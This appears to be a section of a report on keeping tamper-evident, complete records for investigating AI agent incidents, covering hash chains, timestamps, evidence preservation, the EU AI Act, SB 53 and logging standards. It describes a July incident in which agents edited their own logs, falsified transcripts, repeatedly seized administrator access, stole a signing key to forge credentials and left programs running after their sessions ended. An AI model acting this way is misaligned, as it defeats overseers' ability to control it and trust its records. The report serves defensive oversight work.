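Some agents edited log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them by a separate mechanism. A company can protect its payment agent's records in the same way by having the scaffold send each entry to another system as soon as it is written. Neither the agent nor anyone who administers it should be able to log in to that system.

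The receiving system should use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. This protection is only as reliable as the controls on who can turn it off. In the July incident, agents repeatedly gained administrator access to Artifactory, so any safeguard that an Artifactory administrator could remove would have provided little protection. METR concluded in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that observe agents as "security-critical infrastructure".

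A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes even if someone gets past these controls. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

In a toy version, each entry has a code number and the starting fingerprint is 0. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the entry's code, and dividing by 97.

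| Entry | Code | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 1 to "list on" (code 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account list off | 41 | 41 | 12 |
| 2. Approver consents | 17 | 27 | 1 |
| 3. Payment sent | 58 | 22 | 89 |

Changing the first entry changes every later fingerprint, so the old fingerprints no longer match. Deleting the second entry changes the last fingerprint from 22 to 68. With this toy function, anyone could easily find a false entry that still leads to 22. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints and are designed to make that impractical.

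But someone who changes the first entry can also recalculate the rest of the chain. The numbers 12, 1 and 89 form a valid chain. The company therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with someone outside its control, such as its insurer. If the insurer holds 22, a chain that ends in 89 is evidence of tampering, and so is a chain that stops after the second entry. Entries written since the last deposit can still be changed without detection, so a company that deposits a fingerprint every minute leaves at most a minute's entries exposed.

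The logging system can also sign each entry with a secret key, which proves that the entry came from someone who had the key. OpenAI says that in the July incident, agents stole a signing key from Artifactory and used it to forge administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted. So a company should keep the log's key on a machine that the agent can't reach.

### What a hash chain cannot prove

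A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the entries since the company deposited the fingerprint, but not that an entry was true when written. If OpenAI had protected its transcripts in this way, they would still have shown "SPOOFTEST" as the result of the command. To detect a false entry, investigators need a record of the same event from another source. In the payment case, the scaffold should record the account number it sent, and the payment tool should record the one it received, so that a mismatch would show that at least one record is wrong.

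A chain also cannot prove that nothing is missing, because an event that nobody logged leaves no break in it. If the account check never ran, the chain would still be valid without an entry for it, which is another reason to log checks that did not run. The logging system can also write an entry every minute when nothing happens, so that investigators can distinguish a quiet period, with sixty entries an hour, from a period when logging had stopped, with none.

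### Times and links between events

Each system in the payment case has its own clock. The company should synchronise the clocks with a common reference and record how far off each may be. If two clocks are each within e seconds of the true time, investigators can be sure of the order of two events only if the recorded times differ by more than 2e. For example, if each clock may be off by two seconds, investigators can't be sure that an invoice agent's request stamped 14:00:03 by one clock came before a batch agent's request stamped 14:00:05 by another. The simplest remedy is for the bank to number requests as they arrive, since the order of arrival matters there.

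Investigators can work out the order of some events without timestamps. An agent can't have read a message before another agent wrote it, so a link between the two events fixes their order. The step identifiers that Mahale asks for create such links within a run, and companies can extend them to events in other systems. The bank transfer would cite the payment request, the request would cite the agent's step, and the step would cite the email. If the transfer cites a request that is not in the log, investigators know which record is missing.

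The scaffold, not the agent, should assign identifiers. On the July message board, agents chose their own names, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They also believed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. The links between records also need to cover programs that an agent leaves running. One of the sampled messages came from a program that was still sending messages over three hours after the agent's transcript ended.

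A link shows that the agent received the email before it requested the payment. Investigators still need a replay to determine whether the email changed its decision.

### Preserving records at the first alarm

Records can disappear while a company is repairing the damage. OpenAI describes an alarm on June 27, after which staff linked unusual network activity to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. The next day it switched to a fresh copy, and it told Wijk and colleagues that this switch erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's statements about preserving the storage and erasing the messages can both be true if the preserved storage included those messages. The investigators saw none of the messages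 and had only one transcript from before the switch.

Preserved files also helped solve the case. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside storage account. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. OpenAI then realised that the two companies might be investigating the same attack.

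After a suspicious payment, the company should suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs, settings and databases before anyone corrects them. It should also ask the bank and the email provider to keep their records. Reinstalling a compromised machine may be urgent, but it destroys any data that hasn't been copied. Disconnecting the machine from the network first can stop the harm while leaving time to make a copy. Some of this work will turn out to be unnecessary because of false alarms, but the company can't recover data it has overwritten.

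### Reasoning with a gap

Some records will be missing despite these precautions. Leaving a missing event out of the causal model can change the verdict, as it did in the batch agent case. A better approach is to keep a variable for that event, list every value it could have had, and work out the verdict for each. Suppose investigators know that both agents requested the payment and that the bank made only one transfer, but the record of what the bank did with each request is missing. The verdicts below use Halpern's modified definition.

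| What the bank may have done | Invoice agent's request | Batch agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the invoice agent's request, then rejected the other as a duplicate | Cause | Not a cause |
| Paid the batch agent's request, then rejected the other as a duplicate | Not a cause | Cause |
| Merged the two requests into one transfer | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Paid the invoice agent's request and never received the other | Cause | Not a cause |

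Without further evidence, investigators can't say that either request was a cause. But suppose the ledger shows that the transfer carried the invoice agent's reference, and that the bank gives merged transfers a new reference. This excludes the second and third rows. In both remaining rows, the invoice agent's request was a cause and the batch agent's was not, so the verdict is certain even though the gap remains. Investigators should therefore look first for evidence that separates rows with different verdicts, and they don't need to fill gaps that don't affect the verdict.

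How much a gap in the records matters can depend on the question. Under the version of degree of responsibility for the modified definition, the invoice agent's degree is 1/2 if the bank rejected the second request and 1 if the bank never received it. If the suppliers have agreed to share losses by that measure, the investigators would have to report a range from 1/2 to 1 or keep looking for the rejection message.

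Investigators should find out how the record was lost before they use the frequency of each possibility to narrow the list. If the bank rejects a thousand duplicates for every request that goes astray, the first row looks far more likely than the fourth, but this inference assumes that the record was equally likely to go missing in either case. That is probably true if a routine reset erased the record, but not if it was deleted by someone who stood to gain from the uncertainty.

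## What do laws and standards require to be kept?

Records often disappear because nothing required the company to keep them. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to log what their AI systems do and to report serious incidents. Its logging rules do not apply yet, and they probably won't cover the agent in the payment case when they do. The records available to investigators would then depend largely on technical standards, the default settings of logging software and the company's contract with the model's developer.

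### The AI Act's logging rules

The logging rules cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. They apply to providers, who develop a system and market it under their own name, and to deployers, who use it in their work. In the payment case, the agent's supplier would be the provider and the company using it would be the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications to the system, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring it. But the article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified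 the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. One provider might log everything its mail tool returns, while another logs only that the tool ran, and both could argue that they comply.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

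Six months is long enough if a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice after six weeks, but not if an auditor discovers the loss a year later. The restriction to logs under a company's control may matter more. If the agent's provider rents its model from another company, that company's servers hold the raw reasoning trace and the details of how the model ran. These two articles do not require that company to keep anything, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the payment agent.

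### Which systems do the rules cover, and from when?

The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect a week before that date and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products.

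The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the main listed areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. An agent that sorts job applications would be covered, but one that pays a company's suppliers would not fit any of these areas. Systems in use before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore run an old high-risk agent for years without having to log anything under the Act.

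The duty to report serious incidents begins on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but on the two later dates according to Latvijas Banka. The amendment postponed the chapter that contains the logging duties and the test for what counts as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 73. Until the test applies, however, no system is formally high-risk and providers have nothing to report, so in practice the duty seems to begin on the later dates.

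### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including death, serious damage to health and serious harm to property.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report such an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. METR estimated that a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months, so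 many first reports will probably give only a suspected cause.

The provider then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the payment case, the supplier could use a copy of the agent, but not the live one, to test whether rewriting its instructions fixed the problem. The article counts corrective action as part of the investigation, so the limit probably covers repairs too.

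This protection is limited. The provider only has to inform the authorities, and doesn't have to wait for their consent or save the old version first. The rule also doesn't apply to deployers, so the company's own administrator could switch the account list back on an hour after the loss, without recording that it had been off, and not breach the rule.

The 2026 amendments could help more, because they let the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, order companies under its supervision to keep all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. The Office can also demand access to their systems and fine those that refuse. But it can use the information only for the purposes of the Act, so a company that lost money could not count on this evidence when suing its supplier. An order also cannot recover anything a supervised company has already deleted.

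### Duties on the developers of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents whatever the model was used for. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet this duty.

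Signatories report the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and their response. They also provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's harmful outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that they must report related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. It also says that if some information is missing at first, they must report what they know and record what is missing.

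Ezell and colleagues objected that the third draft of the Code asked for a root cause analysis without describing how to conduct one or what information to base it on. The final version partly addresses this by naming inputs, outputs and safeguards. It still doesn't require a replay, so a developer could support its analysis with only the model's reasoning trace, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Signatories keep the documentation of an incident for at least five years. This covers what they gathered after the incident, but it doesn't oblige them to keep ordinary logs before they know an incident has occurred.

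California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage
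- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The agents' falsification of their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack might fall under the last of these, depending on how much additional risk it revealed. An SB 53 report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Investigators would need other records to find the cause.

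One stolen payment would probably not count as serious harm to property under the Code, and it would not qualify under SB 53.

### What do the technical standards define?

The AI Act lets providers choose most of the events to log, so they will look to standards for detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, are both in preparation. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft also covers what the instructions for use should contain and which events deployers need for monitoring.

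The 2025 draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (available in part from iTeh Standards), also bases the choice of what to log on risk. Companies must log events connected with inputs and outputs, but they select the relevant ones by assessing which risks those events help to manage. According to the draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". An entry can include a timestamp, the component it came from, an event-type code, the content itself and a severity rating. The clause on traceability recommends timestamps but does not require them. It also recommends keeping entries in the order of events where technically feasible.

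One of its firm requirements, which could be very useful to investigators, is that the technical documentation must explain how the company decided which events to log, how accurate its timestamps are and what happens when the log runs out of memory. Suppose the payment log contains no entry for the account check. If the documentation specifies that the scaffold logs every check, the missing entry suggests that the check never ran. If the scaffold logs only blocked payments, the check could equally have run and let the payment through.

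Many developers will first encounter a different standard, the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read another's data. The conventions assign each field a level of importance. In the versions from late 2025, the levels were:

| Field | Level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, model provider | Required |
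| Name of the model requested | Required if available |
| Random seed | Required if the request included one |
| Name of the model that answered, temperature, token counts | Recommended |
| System prompt, input and output messages, tool descriptions | Off by default |
| Arguments and results of tool calls | Off by default |

Logging software leaves out the fields in the last two rows unless a developer turns them on, because this text can be long and often contains personal information. Chen and colleagues' experiment with removing inputs suggests that investigators need these fields most. The conventions also allow developers to store the text elsewhere and put only a reference to it in the log. A company could then restrict access to the text and delete it on a different schedule from the log.

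### Vehicle recorders

UN Regulation 157 already requires some cars to record whether the driver or the automated system was in control. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on certain roads until they ask the driver to take over. Each car must record when the system was activated and deactivated, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Every entry has a date and time, accurate to about a second, and a reason where one applies, such as whether the driver switched the system off or overrode it by turning the wheel. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running and to read the data after a serious crash.

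Several of these ideas would transfer well to agents. A scaffold could record each change in who was able to act, with separate reason codes for approval by a click, approval under a standing rule and approval after a time limit. If the regulation's rule on software versions applied to agents, investigators could tell which model had made a payment.

Control is harder to assign for an agent than for a car, where either the driver or the automation is responsible for driving at any moment. In the payment case, the agent chose the account and the approver consented, so a record of who was "in control" at 14:00 would leave out one of them. Approving also differs from taking the wheel because the approver sees only what the screen displays, while a driver can see the road.

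The recorder also stores far less than a replay requires. It logs the request for the driver to take over, but not everything the sensors detected beforehand. Crash investigators can also use skid marks, damage and witnesses. An agent's failure leaves few traces outside computer records, so such a sparse record would be a poor substitute for the agent's full input.

### Which facts would survive in the payment case?

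The table shows what each set of rules would preserve. The first two rows assume that the rules apply, although they probably would not.

| Rules | Tool result | Policy setting | Approver's screen | Model version | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and draft standards, if the agent were high-risk | If judged relevant to risk | If judged relevant to risk | Not specified | Probably | No |
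| Code of Practice, if the loss were a serious incident | If still available as part of the input | Unlikely | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry, default fields | No | No | No | Name only | Seed, if the request included one |
| OpenTelemetry, optional fields on | Yes | No | No | Name only | Seed, if the request included one |
| A recorder like the one in cars | No | Only if a change of setting counted as an event | No | Yes | No |

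None of them would reliably preserve what the approver saw on screen. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with the Act, because they miss the unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight behind many serious failures. That is a sensible reading of the Act's aims, but Article 12 itself requires a record of who checked the result only for biometric identification.

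A random seed alone is also not enough for an exact replay, and the model's name omits details such as numerical precision. None of these rules requires a developer to keep an old model available to run. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't give outside investigators access to them.

Some of the evidence would survive because EU rules against money laundering make banks keep transaction records for five years. The ledger entry should therefore still exist after the agent's logs are gone. Investigators could then prove that the company lost the money without being able to find out why the agent sent it.

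### Reasons to keep less

Full inputs are sensitive. The payment agent's mailbox, for example, contains names, telephone numbers and perhaps a supplier's mention of an employee's illness. European data protection law allows companies to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Investigating losses is a legitimate purpose, but a company would struggle to justify keeping every email for ten years in case one turned out to matter.

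Removing personal details reduces the risk but can also remove evidence. If the logging software blanked out all account numbers, investigators could not tell that the agent had copied the number from the fraudster's email. They could still tell if the software replaced each number with its own code everywhere it appeared. But a replay using the codes might go differently from the original run, because even small input changes can alter what a model does. The company could keep the original text encrypted, give analysts the coded version and decrypt the original only after a loss.

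Some customers have contracts under which the model's developer stores nothing. A bank or hospital may have good reasons to insist on this, and it can still keep inputs and outputs on its own systems, but it loses anything that only the developer can see. OpenAI has a partial solution for reasoning traces. It can return them to these customers in encrypted form, and the customers can send them back with the next request. If the customer saved the encrypted trace and OpenAI kept the key, investigators could later read the trace with help from both.

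Trade secrets create a similar conflict, because a supplier may not want a rival to see its prompts or safety filters. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what companies should retain and show to investigators on request. This allows a supplier to show an investigator its prompt without publishing it. Under the 2026 amendments, a company facing a decision by the AI Office can see the Office's file, subject to the protection of other companies' business secrets, but this provision does not give the incident's victim the same right.

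Storage costs depend on what the company saves. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions in a run, and its input grows steadily to 100,000 tokens of about four bytes each. Saving the entire input at every step takes about 10 megabytes, but saving only the new text takes 0.4. At 1,000 runs a day, six months of the shorter version would fill about 73 gigabytes, which costs less than two dollars a month at two cents per gigabyte. (The scaffold also has to log whenever it deletes or summarises earlier text, or nobody could rebuild the full input.)

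Snapshots are the most expensive records to keep. Copying a 10-gigabyte supplier database before every run would produce about 1.8 million gigabytes in six months and cost around $36,000 a month. Keeping one copy a day and a log of every change would reduce this to roughly 1,800 gigabytes plus the log, or about $40 a month. According to the draft ISO standard, logging can also slow a system down and make it more complex, so the total cost would be higher than the storage bill.

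### How long should records last?

Developers' retention periods are often much shorter than six months. In 2025, OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, and Google kept those from the Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic's usual limit was also 30 days, but it could keep material flagged as a violation of its usage policy for up to two years. Keeping flagged material longer matches retention to risk, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem. A filter for abusive requests would be unlikely to flag a routine payment, even a mistaken one.

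Companies that use agents could set their own retention periods according to risk. Suppose 2% of payments go to new or changed accounts. Keeping full records of those payments for six years and of all others for six months would take only about 22% more storage than keeping everything for six months. The company would hold far less personal data than if it kept everything for six years.

Courts can also extend retention after a problem arises. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. Its duty to save new data ended that September. The order preserved no logs for customers under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had none to save.

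A narrower order, covering one agent and a few weeks, would intrude much less, but it still works only if someone notices the loss before routine deletion. A company could check how long it took to discover its past frauds and choose a basic retention period that would have covered nearly all of them. If the typical delay is 45 days and a model developer deletes everything after 30, the developer will usually have nothing left to preserve, however quickly the company reacts after discovering the fraud.
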